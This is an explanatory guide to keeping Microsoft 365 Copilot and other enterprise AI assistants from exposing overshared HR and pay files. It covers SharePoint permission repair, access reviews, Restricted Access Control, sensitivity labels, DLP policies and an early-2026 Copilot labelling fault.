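Microsoft presents both settings as a way to gain time for a permissions review, and in its 2026 guide it tells administrators to remove the interim protections once they have corrected access. The settings are temporary mainly because neither changes who has access. The all-staff group can still open the pay spreadsheet on a hidden site, and Copilot can find it again as soon as someone removes the flag. A lasting fix requires changing the permissions themselves, either file by file or with a policy such as Restricted Access Control.

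Hiding sites also makes Copilot less useful, because it can't tell anyone how a project is going if it can't read the project's site. Microsoft has a commercial interest in making this point, since customers pay for answers based on their own files and may not renew if those answers lack detail, but the point is still correct.

Redmond, who writes for Microsoft 365 for IT Pros, sees Restricted Content Discovery more as a front-line defence for confidential sites than as a stopgap. There is a good case for leaving it on permanently for a small number of them. Permissions on the HR site may be correct today, but an officer could share another workshop folder with all staff next spring, and the setting would keep Copilot from finding whatever colleagues later saved there. The drawback is that HR can't use Copilot to search its own site. Some HR teams will accept that, and the decision should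 be theirs. Permanently hiding ordinary project sites would limit Copilot too much and give their owners one less reason to fix the permissions.

### A sensible order for the invented firm

The firm can launch the assistant for some of its content while it reviews the rest. It should first remove the all-staff group from the "Pay review" folder. It can then flag the high-risk sites it chose for custom scans, such as HR and finance. Once the index reflects these changes, someone should use an ordinary test account to ask the assistant about pay and redundancies.

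If the test brings up a confidential file, the launch should wait until the firm has restricted access to it and looked for others like it. If it doesn't, the firm can give Copilot to 50 people from ordinary departments and extend it as site owners confirm their permissions. The pilot will mostly show whether Copilot is still useful with the sites still under review hidden. If staff complain that it can't find the sales forecasts, for example, the administrator can review that site next.

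If scans show that all staff have access to hundreds of sites and nobody knows what those sites contain, flagging a few dozen won't be enough. The firm would do better to delay the launch, with a deadline and named people responsible for the worst sites. The flagged sites need deadlines too, because once Copilot stops showing their files, nobody will be in a hurry to restrict access to them.

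## Correcting permissions and keeping them correct

Removing the all-staff group from the invented firm's "Pay review" folder protects this year's spreadsheet, but an HR officer planning another workshop could share another folder with all staff. A lasting fix needs someone who knows what the site is for, and settings that make the mistake harder to repeat.

### Repairing one site

In its 2026 guide, Microsoft tells companies to remove excess users, groups and links from a high-risk site, correct its permission inheritance, and assign or confirm an owner. Settling ownership first makes more sense, because no report can show who needs the files.

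A site ownership policy can help find an owner for a site that has none. Microsoft's *Monitor SharePoint site ownership automatically with site ownership policies* recommends requiring at least two owners per site. If a site has fewer, the policy sends monthly emails to possible owners, such as members who have used the site in the past 180 days and the managers of owners who have left. Those managers may get one email or none, because Microsoft 365 deletes a leaver's details after 30 days. A recently active member may also be the wrong person to decide who can read a redundancy plan. For HR, finance and legal sites, the administrator should ask the head of department to name an owner.

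The owner then decides who needs the content. Listing the 12 people who need the pay files is easier than searching 5,000 names for those who don't. If two directors also need the spreadsheet but can open it only through the all-staff group, the owner should add them by name before removing that group. The owner should remove company-wide links and oversized groups at the same time.

Restoring inheritance needs more care. It is safe on the "Pay review" folder if only the HR team needs the folder, but on a disciplinary file that an HR manager had deliberately closed to colleagues, it would let the whole department in. An administrator who removes every exception on a site could therefore cause new oversharing. Where an exception is deliberate, the owner should keep it and make it obvious, for example by moving the pay files to their own library or site with a name that shows who can read them.

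Finally, someone should sign in with an account that should have lost access and try to open the spreadsheet at its address. Asking Copilot isn't enough, because it won't find anything on a hidden site whether or not the repair worked. If the file still opens, the cause may be a nested group. The administrator can check this in the report of every site an account can open, which shows whether access is direct or through a group, according to Microsoft's *New permissions report available in SharePoint admin center*. Once the file no longer opens, the administrator can make the site findable again, wait for the index to update and repeat the question in Copilot. One of the 12 people who need the file should also check that they can still open it.

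### Sending the questions to site owners

An administrator with thousands of sites can't discuss each one, but can use site access reviews to ask site owners to check who has access. Microsoft's *Initiate site access reviews for Data access governance reports* explains that administrators normally can't see file-level details, for compliance reasons, and that owners are better placed to judge who needs access.

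The administrator selects up to 100 sites from a permission report, or more with PowerShell, Microsoft's command-line tool. Each site owner gets an email with a link to a list of the relevant items on the site, down to individual files. Each item has a "Manage access" button, which lets the owner remove people, groups or links. The owner then selects "Complete review" and can add a comment for the administrator.

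What the owner sees in a review depends on which report the administrator bases it on. A review based on the report about all-staff sharing shows only sharing from the last 28 days, plus any of the site's groups that contain the all-staff group, so it would miss the "Pay review" folder. A review based on the site permissions report also covers older access and has a column showing whether an item is open to all staff.

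That column is more useful than the number of users beside it, because the page counts a person twice if she has access through both a group and a link. Microsoft's explanation of the total is confusing because it adds 40, 10 and 20 users and gets 80.

### Why reviews stall

In CoreView's 2026 survey, 63 percent of organisations said they defer or limit user access reviews because the reviews take too much time, and 46 percent said they struggle to get employees to complete them. These figures cover user access reviews in general, so they don't measure how well Microsoft's tool works. The 63 percent also includes both organisations that keep postponing reviews and those that sensibly limit them to their riskiest sites. The difficulty of getting employees to complete reviews is more worrying, because an unfinished review leaves files open after the administrator has found the problem.

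Even owners who are willing to review access may struggle to do it. In *SharePoint Access Reviews*, Lonsdale describes opening a review that showed 16 users with access to an item, while the "Manage access" window listed only four people by name. Lonsdale attributes the difference to groups, whose members the window didn't show. Some of it could also come from double counting, so the true number might be lower than 16. The owner would have to look up each group elsewhere before she could complete the review. Lonsdale writes for Lightning Tools, which sells permission reports that supply the missing information, but anyone with a test site can repeat the comparison.

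The emailed request may look suspicious to owners, so Microsoft now lets administrators customise it. If an owner ignores the request, the review stays "pending", and Microsoft describes no deadline after which the access ends. An owner in a hurry could presumably also select "Complete review" without removing anything.

Sending fewer reviews would help. Microsoft allows 1,000 reviews a month from the site permissions report, so a tenant with 20,000 sites would need 20 months to cover them all once. Lonsdale recommends choosing sites by risk instead, with HR, finance, legal and executive sites reviewed far more often than an archive nobody has opened in two years. That is sound if someone has checked what the archive contains. The administrator can also ask a more specific question. "Should all 5,000 staff be able to open this folder?" takes a minute to answer, while a request to review a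 site's permissions could take an afternoon.

In April 2026, Microsoft announced a new administrator role with a file-level view of permissions. According to Microsoft's *What's New in Security & Compliance for SharePoint*, people with this role can see file names and change permissions on sites they don't own. If a pay file is open to the whole company, they can restrict access without waiting for the owner, then tell the owner afterwards. Few people should have the role, since even a file name such as "Leeds redundancies" can reveal sensitive information.

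### Locking a dangerous site

Restricted Access Control is the quickest way to close off a site that holds many sensitive files. An administrator names up to ten groups, and SharePoint blocks everyone else, including people with earlier permissions or a sharing link. Hiding the site from Copilot would not stop those people from opening the files. Minasyan calls the control a "rapid-response option" that contains the risk while the company corrects the permissions.

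To open a restricted site or file, a person must belong to the named group and also have ordinary permission to open it, according to Microsoft's documentation. This matters when the group is larger than it should be. Suppose the invented firm restricts its HR site to a group of 12 HR staff and 20 line managers, but leaves the "Pay review" folder shared with all staff. The other 4,968 employees lose access at once. The 20 managers can still read the pay spreadsheet, because they are in the group and the all-staff sharing gives them permission. They can't open the HR team's other files because they don't have permission for those.

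The old permissions stay in place, so they will work again if someone removes the policy. By default, staff can also still share files with people outside the named groups, but those people can't open them. Administrators can block such sharing throughout the tenant, including sharing with "everyone except external users". That seems worth doing, because otherwise the site could accumulate new permissions that would also take effect if the policy were removed.

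An administrator has to enable the feature for the whole tenant before using it on any site. Enabling it can take up to an hour, so it is better to do this before an emergency. Private and shared channels in Teams have their own SharePoint sites, and locking the main team's site doesn't lock those. An HR team that plans redundancies in a private channel needs a separate policy for that channel's site.

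Ke and Minasyan confirm that Copilot follows the policy. According to the documentation, people outside the group who had direct permission to a file could still see it in ordinary search results, although they couldn't open it. Microsoft (2026) announced in July that search would apply the policy too, with the rollout due to finish that month.

The policy can also be permanent. In its 2026 guide, Microsoft recommends applying it to business-critical sites when they are created. If the HR site had been locked from the start, the workshop participants couldn't have opened the officer's folder. She would have had to put her slides elsewhere, and her colleague's spreadsheet would have been safe. Microsoft's *Restrict access to a user's OneDrive content to people in a group* describes the same restriction for one person's OneDrive. This is useful because site access reviews don't cover OneDrive.

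### Safer defaults

Administrators can set SharePoint's default sharing link to work for specific people, everyone in the organisation or anyone. Microsoft warns that the "Specific people" setting makes broad internal sharing harder.

A still narrower choice is "People with existing access". *Setting the Sharing Link Default to ‘Only people with existing access’* (2025) explains that this link doesn't change any permissions. Lightning Tools' *Set SharePoint Online default sharing link to People With Existing Access* describes a small test in which the tester shared two files from one library with the same user. The file shared with the ordinary link got its own permissions, while the one shared with the narrower link kept the library's. This default therefore also leaves fewer exceptions for an owner to check later. The University of Tsukuba switched to it from a link that let anyone who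 knew the address edit the file, according to its *Changing Default Values for Sharing in SharePoint and OneDrive* (2023).

Administrators who set these defaults before this autumn should check them again. Microsoft planned to finish rolling out a new sharing design by the end of November 2026. It gives each file one main link that initially works only for people the user has added, though users can widen it to the whole organisation where company policy allows. Microsoft's *The Next Generation of File & Folder Sharing* (2026) states that the existing default-link settings don't apply to this link. Administrators can change its starting audience for a particular site or OneDrive, but not for the whole tenant at once.

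Administrators can set a tenant-wide expiry limit of between 7 and 730 days for company-wide links, but this limit doesn't apply to the new main link either. Office 365 for IT Pros suggests allowing no more than 60 days, because someone who hasn't used a file within two months is unlikely to look for it.

It is also unclear whether the limits affect existing links. Office 365 for IT Pros reports that they don't, while the summary of Microsoft's *Set expiration policies for "People in your organization" sharing links* (2026) states that existing links "expire upon use after rollout". A company should therefore remove old links on its sensitive sites rather than rely on them to expire.

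None of these link settings would have stopped the HR officer, who typed in the name of the all-staff group. Disabling or restricting such groups for sharing, as Microsoft advises, would have prevented this. New sites should also be private by default, so that a team has to decide to open its site to the company. If untrained staff keep creating sites that nobody looks after, an administrator can limit site creation to certain groups, as Microsoft explains, but this may lead people to store files on whatever site they already have.

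### What Microsoft did with its own files

Microsoft's IT department continued to let all full-time employees create sites and made them responsible for what they created. Only the owner and members can open a new workspace until the owner unlocks it. Every six months, a full-time employee must confirm that the workspace is still needed, that the right people have access and that its label and sharing settings are correct. The company may delete workspaces that nobody confirms, but it archives deleted items for an extended period in case someone needs them. Microsoft also looks for sites that share its most confidential data with more than 5,000 users and makes their owners fix them.

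The department recommends allowing company-wide links, at least as a secondary option, for everything except highly confidential files. Before these links existed, employees shared files with large security groups when they didn't know which group contained the right people and didn't want to add them one by one.

Suppose a manager wants comments on a draft from 30 people in four departments, whose groups have 900 members in total. If she shares the draft with the four groups, all 900 members can find it through Copilot. If she emails a company-wide link to the 30 people, those 30 can find it, and so can anyone who later opens a forwarded link. Giving only those 30 people access to the file would be safer still, but busy people avoid it.

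The argument is a good reason to choose a company-wide link over a large group, but not over a link for named people. The department acknowledges that the risk also grows if someone copies the link onto a page that many staff read. Microsoft publishes no figures showing that its own employees stopped using large groups once they had the links, so the advice is based on its experience.

Stricter defaults don't conflict with this advice, because a default only determines which link is used when the sender doesn't choose one. Microsoft itself no longer uses company-wide links as the default. The best arrangement for most companies is probably to default to a link that gives nobody new access, keep the company-wide link one or two clicks away for ordinary documents, and block it on HR and finance sites. The all-staff group should be unavailable for everyday sharing. A company that blocks company-wide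 links everywhere but leaves large groups available may well increase oversharing.

### Regular checks and old files

Permissions that are correct today will become wrong as people change jobs and projects end. Microsoft's site attestation policies prompt owners to confirm periodically that a site is still needed and that its members, permissions and sharing settings are right. Microsoft's *Request recurring site attestations for SharePoint sites* lists intervals of 3, 6 or 12 months. Owners who don't respond get three monthly notices. After that, the policy can do nothing, make the site read-only, or make it read-only and later archive it.

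Making a site read-only does little about oversharing, because people can still view the files and Copilot needs only permission to view. Archiving the site takes the files away from Copilot, which is the policy's greatest benefit according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Using the SharePoint Site Attestation Policy* (2025). But even with the shortest settings, a neglected new site takes about nine months to reach the archive: three before the first notice, three of reminders and three as read-only. With the longest settings, it takes 27 months.

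BYU-Idaho's *Attestation (SharePoint)* describes a yearly review in March, with reminders 90, 60 and 30 days before sites become read-only. A yearly check is little work for owners, but a folder opened to all staff in April could stay open until the following March. Reviewing sensitive sites every six months, as Microsoft does with its own workspaces, seems a reasonable starting point.

Attestation also depends on what the owner looks at. The head of HR who recognised all 12 names on the membership page could have attested the site in good faith while 5,000 people had access to the folder. For sensitive sites, the administrator should send a file-level access review along with the attestation request.

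Inactive-site policies deal with sites that people have stopped using. Owners can confirm that they still want a site, and if they don't reply, the policy can make it read-only or archive it. According to Microsoft, SharePoint also counts activity in connected services such as Teams and Exchange, so a busy team's site still counts as active even if nobody has opened one of its folders since 2021.

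Companies can set retention policies for old files on active sites. Minasyan suggests automatically deleting files that nobody has modified recently. This works for meeting notes and abandoned drafts, but it could be a serious mistake for HR records that the company must keep by law. Companies can move those records to Microsoft 365 Archive, where they remain available to legal searches but not to Copilot. HR and legal staff should set the retention periods, since an administrator can't tell from a file's date whether anyone still needs it.

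### The cost of tightening too far

Removing access nearly always inconveniences someone. Microsoft's *Assess and Remediate Data Oversharing for Copilot Readiness* rates the effect on users as medium and warns that it may fall on people who relied on overly broad permissions. Some of them will have had good reasons. Of the 35 extra readers of the supplier contracts, five might be checking invoices against the agreed prices. If the firm removes access for all 35 without asking them, those five will discover the change when they try to check the next invoices.

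A helpful colleague may then email them the contracts. The copies will sit in mailboxes and OneDrive folders, which site access reviews don't cover, and will stay there when the originals change. Someone may also save a copy to a project site that is open to the whole company. Fixing the permissions on the original files would then have led to several sets of copies that the firm doesn't know about.

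Copilot's answers also get worse. If the invoice checkers have lost access to a contract, Copilot can't tell them what it allows, and may answer from an outdated copy they can still open. Microsoft warns that hiding too many sites has the same effect, but an administrator can make a hidden site findable again by changing one setting. Restoring hundreds of individual permissions is much harder unless someone kept a record of them.

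Before a large clean-up, the firm should export the existing permissions, tell staff when the clean-up will happen, and give them a quick way to ask for access back. If a request takes two weeks, staff will copy files instead of waiting. But it is better to remove access to pay files and redundancy plans first and deal with complaints afterwards.

### How to tell whether the repair is holding

Microsoft's new item-level report can count the items on sensitive sites that are open to all staff. This count is a better measure than the number of completed reviews, which owners can raise just by clicking a button. Microsoft's snapshot reports cover only the day they run, so the company needs to rerun them, perhaps every month for HR and finance.

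A report on files open to everyone should count new ones separately. Suppose it lists 40 files in January and 10 in April. If all 10 were on the January list, the clean-up is working and needs to continue. If eight are new, staff are still opening files to everyone, and the company should look at its sharing settings or training before sending file owners more reviews.

A second measure is to pick 20 completed reviews every quarter and test whether accounts that should have lost access can still open the files. If four of the 20 fail, owners probably don't understand what the reviews show them, and more reminders won't help.

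The company should also track how many people ask for access back and how long they wait. On sites with Restricted Access Control, SharePoint can list the users and sites with the most refusals in the past 28 days. A few refusals are a sign that the policy is working. If the same 15 people in accounts try to open the same site every week, they probably need something on it.

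## Blocking files by sensitivity label

SharePoint permissions depend on where a file is stored. If someone copies the invented firm's pay spreadsheet from the HR site to a project site, the copy takes on the project site's permissions. A sensitivity label, which Microsoft's *Learn about sensitivity labels* compares to a stamp, stays with the file because Office stores it in the file's metadata. A file can have only one label from its organisation, such as "General" or "Confidential". Administrators can use that label to keep Copilot from drawing on the file, even for people who have permission to open it.

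A label's name does not by itself block Copilot from using a file. Bertram (2026), in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, warns that a file can carry the label "Highly Confidential" while no rule for Copilot refers to that label. The effect depends on whether the label only marks the file, also encrypts it, or appears in a data loss prevention policy, which blocks actions involving labelled or sensitive content.

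### One pay file under different settings

Suppose nobody has yet restricted access to the "Pay review" folder, so all 5,000 employees can open the pay spreadsheet. An employee in customer support asks Copilot how pay rises work this year.

If HR has given the spreadsheet a "Confidential" label that only marks it, for example by adding a header to the pages, Copilot still uses the file like any other. The employee gets an answer based on her colleagues' salaries, and Copilot displays the label beside it.

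A label can also encrypt the file, which limits what each person can do with it regardless of the SharePoint permissions. The VIEW usage right lets a person read the file, and EXTRACT, which Office shows as "Copy", lets them copy text out of it. According to Microsoft, Copilot can show someone text from an encrypted file only if they have EXTRACT. If the label gives rights only to the 12 HR staff who need the salary spreadsheet, other employees can't open it and Copilot can't summarise it for them, even if the folder is still open to everyone.

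A firm might instead have a general "Confidential" label that gives rights to all staff. If staff have VIEW but not EXTRACT, Copilot won't summarise the spreadsheet but can link to it, and an employee can open the link and read every salary. If they have the Editor level, which Purview selects by default when an administrator assigns rights, they also have EXTRACT, and Copilot answers as if the file weren't encrypted. Microsoft advises companies to check which labels encrypt files, and what rights those labels grant, before enabling Copilot for teams that handle sensitive data.

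In a data loss prevention policy for Copilot, an administrator can list the sensitivity labels to exclude. Copilot then leaves the contents of files with those labels out of its answers, whether or not the files are encrypted. The employee sees a notice that company policy restricted some content. However, a spreadsheet with an excluded label can still appear in the citations, and she can open it from there and read the figures because the policy doesn't change her access. Copilot's features won't work on that file in Excel.

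| The pay spreadsheet | Can she open it? | What Copilot gives her |
|---|---|---|
| Label that only marks | Yes | An answer based on the salaries |
| Encrypted, with rights for the 12 HR staff | No | No salaries, though the file's title may appear |
| Encrypted, all staff have VIEW but not EXTRACT | Yes | No summary, possibly a link |
| Encrypted, all staff have Editor rights | Yes | An answer based on the salaries |
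| Marked, with a policy that blocks Copilot | Yes | A notice about restricted content, possibly a link |

Only encryption that denies her access will stop her from seeing the salaries. The policy has a more limited effect, much like hiding a site from Copilot, but it applies to individual files and the administrator can choose which staff it covers. The firm could exempt the 12 HR staff so they can still use Copilot on their own files.

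Neither method reliably hides a file's existence. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Use Data Loss Prevention to Stop Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat* (2025) says that Copilot can find an encrypted file through its metadata and mention it. The author hoped the new data loss prevention policy would solve this, but Microsoft's documentation says that blocked files can still appear in citations. The title of a sensitive file, such as a reorganisation plan, should therefore not reveal what the file is about.

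### Encryption in practice

Copilot will still summarise an encrypted file for the person who applied the encryption, because that person always has the EXTRACT usage right. An HR officer who encrypts the pay spreadsheet and tests it from her own account may therefore think the label has failed. She needs to test it from a colleague's account.

The "Do Not Forward" option for encrypted email withholds the EXTRACT right from recipients, but "Encrypt-Only" grants it, so Copilot can summarise an Encrypt-Only message about pay for any recipient. Encryption is less dependable when someone adds it separately from the label. For example, if a user restricts copying of a file labelled "General", Copilot Chat may still return its text to people who have only the VIEW right.

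Some kinds of encryption block Copilot more thoroughly. It can't read files under Double Key Encryption, even when they are open. Microsoft intends this encryption for an organisation's most sensitive data. If staff choose the permissions themselves when they apply a label, Copilot generally can't use the file until someone opens it. Microsoft says much the same about password-protected documents. These restrictions apply even when the person using Copilot is allowed to see the file, so HR would lose Copilot's help with it.

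Encryption can also stop people outside the company, such as an external payroll provider, from opening files. Microsoft advises against making an encrypting label the default for documents, because outside recipients may lack the right software or an account that the company can authorise.

### What the policy covers in 2026

Microsoft introduced the policy for labelled files in November 2024. Microsoft's *MC1088731* (2025) announced its extension to labelled emails, with general availability planned for August 2025. The extension covers only emails sent on or after 1 January 2025, so it doesn't block a labelled 2024 email containing a redundancy list. The policy also doesn't cover calendar invitations.

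Until spring 2026, the policy covered only files in SharePoint and OneDrive, because Copilot looked up a file's label by its web address. Microsoft then extended it to Word, Excel and PowerPoint files in any location, including a laptop's disk (*MC1234661*, 2026). Office now reads the label directly from the file (Microsoft 365 for IT Pros, *Microsoft Extends DLP Policy for Copilot Protection to All Storage Locations*, 2026). According to Topedia's *Microsoft Purview DLP restrictions for Copilot will soon cover additional storage locations* (2026), Microsoft expected to finish the rollout in June. The change does little to reduce oversharing, because colleagues can't normally search each other's laptops.

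An administrator creates the policy in Purview from the "Custom" template, chooses Copilot as the location and lists the labels. She can run it in simulation first to see what it would block. Microsoft says changes can take up to four hours to reach Copilot, so a working policy may seem broken if she tests it right after switching it on.

Even when files are labelled correctly, the policy can't stop Channel Agent, a separate assistant in Teams, from summarising them. It also doesn't check files that an employee uploads to Copilot with a question. An employee could therefore download the pay spreadsheet and upload it for a summary, although by then she could already read it.

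Employees used to see different messages depending on which policy had blocked something. When Microsoft 365 for IT Pros tested Copilot with an email labelled "Confidential" about a fictitious Project Bunny, Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but couldn't disclose it. Since July 2026, employees have seen one standard message, according to Microsoft's *MC1441773* (2026). Redmond's *DLP for Copilot Adds Custom Access Messages* (2026) reports that companies can now also choose where the link in that message leads. The firm could link to instructions for reporting a confidential file that appears in the citations.

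Another label setting stops Word, Excel and PowerPoint from sending a file's contents to features that analyse content. Windows Forum's *Purview Sensitivity Labels Now Block All Office Content Analysis Features* (2026) describes a broader version released this autumn. The setting works inside those three apps, so an administrator shouldn't rely on it to stop Copilot Chat retrieving a stored file.

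### Getting labels onto old files

Blocking by label doesn't protect a pay file from 2021 that has no label. The simplest remedy is for someone in HR to open the file and choose a label. This takes minutes for a handful of pay files, and it may be the only dependable method for a secret reorganisation plan, since only the planners know what the document is. Labelling 100,000 old files this way isn't practical. Choosing correctly also gets harder as the number of labels grows, and Microsoft reports that labels become noticeably less effective when staff have more than five main ones.

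An administrator can set a default label for a document library. If the firm made "Confidential" the default in HR's library, the next pay review saved there would be labelled automatically. But the default generally applies only to new files and to old ones that somebody edits, so a spreadsheet last edited in 2021 stays unlabelled.

Labelling a SharePoint site does not label the files on it. The site's label can control its privacy and sharing settings, but the files don't inherit it. If a firm labels its HR site "Confidential" and then blocks "Confidential" files from Copilot, it may not have blocked any pay files.

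Automatic labelling can reach old files that nobody opens. A policy searches stored files for patterns such as national insurance numbers and labels the files that match. It has the same weaknesses as scans for sensitive files, so it may well miss a reorganisation plan.

The firm would probably do best to label its known pay files and plans by hand, set default labels on the HR and finance libraries, and use automatic labelling for the rest. It should check a sample of the automatic labels before adding them to the Copilot policy. Staff will soon stop taking the labels seriously if Copilot can't answer from harmless files, such as a canteen menu whose phone number the software mistook for a tax reference.

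### Why coverage can look better than it is

The policy has no effect on unlabelled files, and Bertram explains that an administrator can't write a catch-all rule for them. Nor can an administrator set the policy to search those files for salaries. It can check for sensitive information types, but only in the text a user enters.

A company can label nearly every file and still leave pay files and HR records available to Copilot. If it made "General" the default label for new documents and required staff to keep some label on every file, a report would show almost complete coverage. But a pay review that its author left as "General" would be just as available to Copilot as before. Microsoft warns that default and mandatory labels can lead to inaccurate labelling without training. The share of known pay files and HR records that have the right label is a better measure than overall coverage.

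Copies make even that figure too optimistic. Suppose the same salaries exist in five files, such as drafts and exports that staff made before anyone applied labels, and that each has an 80 percent chance of having the right label. If those chances are independent, the probability that all five do is only about a third:

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

Copilot may skip the final version and answer from an unlabelled draft, which is also worse for the employee because the figures may be wrong. Copies that staff make after a file is labelled keep the label. Files that Copilot generates are also less of a worry now. Kusenberg (2026) found in *Copilot Created the Document* that a Word report Copilot made from a "Highly Confidential" conversation received that label automatically. Since 1 July 2026, such files have taken the highest label among their sources, but a file made only from an unlabelled pay file inherits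 no label.

Microsoft plans to close part of this gap. According to Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026), a new control would keep unlabelled files out of answers from Cowork, another of Microsoft's AI products, if Purview has already classified them as sensitive. Microsoft estimates that it will release the control in January 2027. The control would presumably not block old files that Purview has never examined.

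### The separate policy on prompts

Microsoft's newer policy on prompts checks what an employee types. If the text contains a card number, for example, Copilot refuses to answer and doesn't search the company's files or the web. The policy doesn't cure oversharing, but it is easily confused with the policy that blocks labelled files, because the two have almost the same name and administrators set them up in the same place. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Purview Launches New DLP Policy to Control Copilot Prompts* (2025) reported that a preview started in November 2025 and that general availability was planned for late March 2026. Microsoft has since announced general availability, and according to its notice *MC1181998*, tenants on every licence tier can use the policy. Sensitivity labels, by contrast, require an E5 licence or an add-on to E3, according to Microsoft's guidance on using them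 with Copilot.

The prompt policy allows the question "How are pay rises being decided this year?" because the wording contains nothing sensitive. Copilot can then answer from the open spreadsheet, since the policy doesn't examine the file's contents.

Microsoft suggests adding the code name of a confidential merger to the policy, so that Copilot refuses any question that uses it. This would mostly stop people who already know the name, including those working on the deal. An employee who doesn't know it could still ask whether another company is buying the firm without triggering the block. A refusal might even confirm a rumour for someone who tries a suspected code name.

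Microsoft also supplies a ready-made policy, which could give a false sense of security. It scans only prompts for dozens of identifiers, such as passport and bank account numbers. It starts in simulation mode, so it records matches but blocks nothing until an administrator changes the setting. A company that sees a Copilot policy listed in Purview should check whether it applies to labels or prompts, and whether anyone has switched it on.

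### The fault in early 2026

Correct labels and policies work only if Copilot applies them. In January and February 2026, Copilot Chat summarised emails labelled confidential in users' own Sent Items and Drafts folders, despite company policies that should have excluded them. Microsoft tracked the fault as CW1226324 and dated it from 21 January. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) gives this as the day customers first reported it. The Stack, a technology news site, found it unclear whether the date referred to those reports or to an update that caused the fault. If customers first reported the fault that day, it had begun earlier.

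Microsoft blamed a "code issue" in an alert on 3 February and began deploying a fix within three hours, according to the alerts The Stack saw. But on 19 February it was still monitoring the fix's spread and expected to finish by its next update, due on 24 February. It later said it had deployed a configuration update to enterprise customers worldwide.

In the same statement, Microsoft said the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see" and that its access controls and data protection policies had "remained intact". The claim about access appears to be right. But the policies were intact only in the sense that they were still configured, since Copilot Chat was not applying them.

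Microsoft did not answer The Stack's questions about whether Copilot had sent any data out of organisations or whether sensitive information had crossed boundaries within them. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros called for a post-incident report. It asked whether the error had always existed or came with a later change, and how testing had missed it, since checking the Sent Items folder seems an obvious test.

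The safeguard failed, but the failure didn't let one employee see another's files. A manager could get a summary of her own confidential draft email about redundancies, but her team couldn't. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* presumes that Copilot could also read incoming messages quoted in sent threads, but the manager would normally have received those too. Cleaning up permissions would not have prevented the fault, because they were already right and Copilot did not apply the policy. It would help with the pay spreadsheet, which is exposed because its permissions are wrong, even though Copilot follows its rules.

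The fault still mattered to companies that had promised a client or regulator that they would keep labelled material away from AI tools. It also shows the danger of leaving a pay file open to all staff and relying on the policy to keep Copilot away from it. If a similar fault affected SharePoint files, Copilot could use that file to answer questions from any of the 5,000 employees. Administrators can repeat the Project Bunny test from time to time, using a labelled document as well as an email in Sent Items.

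### Labels alongside correct permissions

Labels are most useful where folder permissions don't protect a file. If an HR colleague emails the pay spreadsheet to a director, who saves it on an open project site, fixing the original folder's permissions doesn't protect that copy. A label that encrypts the file so that only named people can open it still protects the copy, and a Copilot policy based on the label at least keeps it out of Copilot's answers. Labels also help with overshared folders that nobody has found yet, as long as someone has labelled the files in them.

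One kind of label protection can preserve a permission mistake after a file is downloaded. Microsoft lets a library's default label apply the current SharePoint permissions to files when someone downloads them. If only HR can open the library, only HR can open the downloaded copy. But if someone has opened the "Pay review" folder to all 5,000 staff, they can presumably all read a spreadsheet downloaded from it.

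Michael Bargury of Zenity, quoted in People Matters' *Microsoft Copilot could expose confidential layoff plans to employees*, compares keeping sensitive data out of an agent's reach to a game of Whac-a-Mole. He recommends detecting exposures and reacting fast. The comparison fits labelling old files one by one, but it fits permission repairs less well, because a single repair can protect a whole folder, including unlabelled files.

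The firm should therefore remove the all-staff group from the folder first, then encrypt the pay files for the people who need them and add the files' label to the Copilot policy. Copilot should then expose a file only if its permissions are too broad and its label is missing or wrong. Suppose 50 of the firm's 1,000 sensitive files are open to too many people, and 80 percent of the 1,000 have the right label. If the two kinds of mistake were unrelated, the policy would leave about 10 files exposed to Copilot. The mistakes are probably related, because someone in a hurry may save a file in the wrong folder and also forget the label. If half of the 50 open files lack the right label, 25 remain exposed.

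## The same problem in other vendors' assistants and in agents

A Copilot policy doesn't apply to other vendors' assistants, and many firms use more than one assistant. Google builds Gemini into Gmail, Docs and Drive. Glean sells an assistant that searches across a company's separate systems. The chat service Slack has its own assistant, Slackbot, and employees can connect ChatGPT or Claude to company files and messages.

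Google, Glean, Slack and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, say much the same as Microsoft, that the assistant uses only what the person asking is already allowed to open. If all 5,000 employees can open the invented firm's pay spreadsheet, any of these assistants could use it in an answer once someone connects the assistant to the folder. The products differ more in what happens after an administrator corrects a permission.

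### Live checks and copied permission lists

Glean copies content from connected systems into its own index, along with the lists of who may read it. When an employee asks a question, Glean checks her identity against the copied lists, according to its *Core security principles*. It builds the index by reading SharePoint with app-only access, because access tied to one user would make a complete index impossible. Glean therefore relies on the copied lists to keep a marketing employee out of HR's files, and those lists can be out of date.

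By default, Glean refreshes Google Drive groups every hour and Microsoft 365 groups every three hours. SharePoint normally notifies it when someone changes a file's permissions, with a scheduled check every three days as a fallback. Glean's *Connector refresh rates* says these intervals are not guaranteed. Suppose that at 9 a.m. an administrator updates the Microsoft 365 payroll group to remove the payroll clerk who moved to marketing. Glean may not fetch the new membership until noon, and then has to process it. Until it finishes, she presumably can't open the pay file but could still get an answer based on it.

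The copying can also fail. In December 2024, Glean's testers noticed that changes affecting only permissions in SharePoint were no longer arriving on time. Glean's *Security FAQ* attributes this to a probable change in Microsoft's interface. To fix it, Glean asked customers for a broader permission that would also allow writing, although it says it only reads their content. Glean usually drops a deleted file from its index within minutes or hours, but if the deletion notice goes missing, the file can stay there until the next full crawl, up to 28 days later. Glean's *Frequently asked questions (FAQ)* adds that its support staff can remove sensitive items immediately.

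Slack searches outside systems live, using an authorisation from each user, and stores none of those systems' data in its databases. Slack's *How we built enterprise search to be secure and private* says that "staleness simply isn't possible", although Slack's app may keep some results until it reloads. Slack's *Securing the Agentic Enterprise* (2025) states that a revoked permission takes effect with the user's next query, and contrasts this with "syncing permissions hourly". The technical point is sound, although Slack has a commercial interest in criticising products that copy permissions.

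ChatGPT can work either way. When an employee connects her own Google account, ChatGPT follows that account's permissions and doesn't automatically build a personal index, according to OpenAI. An administrator can also set up indexing of Google Drive for the whole company, and OpenAI says existing users then don't need to do anything. An index needs some record of who may read each file, so a delay like Glean's seems likely, though this is an inference. The two routes also have separate controls, and OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* warns that restricting live actions doesn't necessarily restrict synced data, or vice versa.

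Slack says it enforces the user's permissions on every request from an outside assistant, such as Anthropic's Claude, and lets administrators choose what each assistant can reach. These controls cover only data in Slack. Before connecting Claude to another system, an administrator should find out whose account the connection uses.

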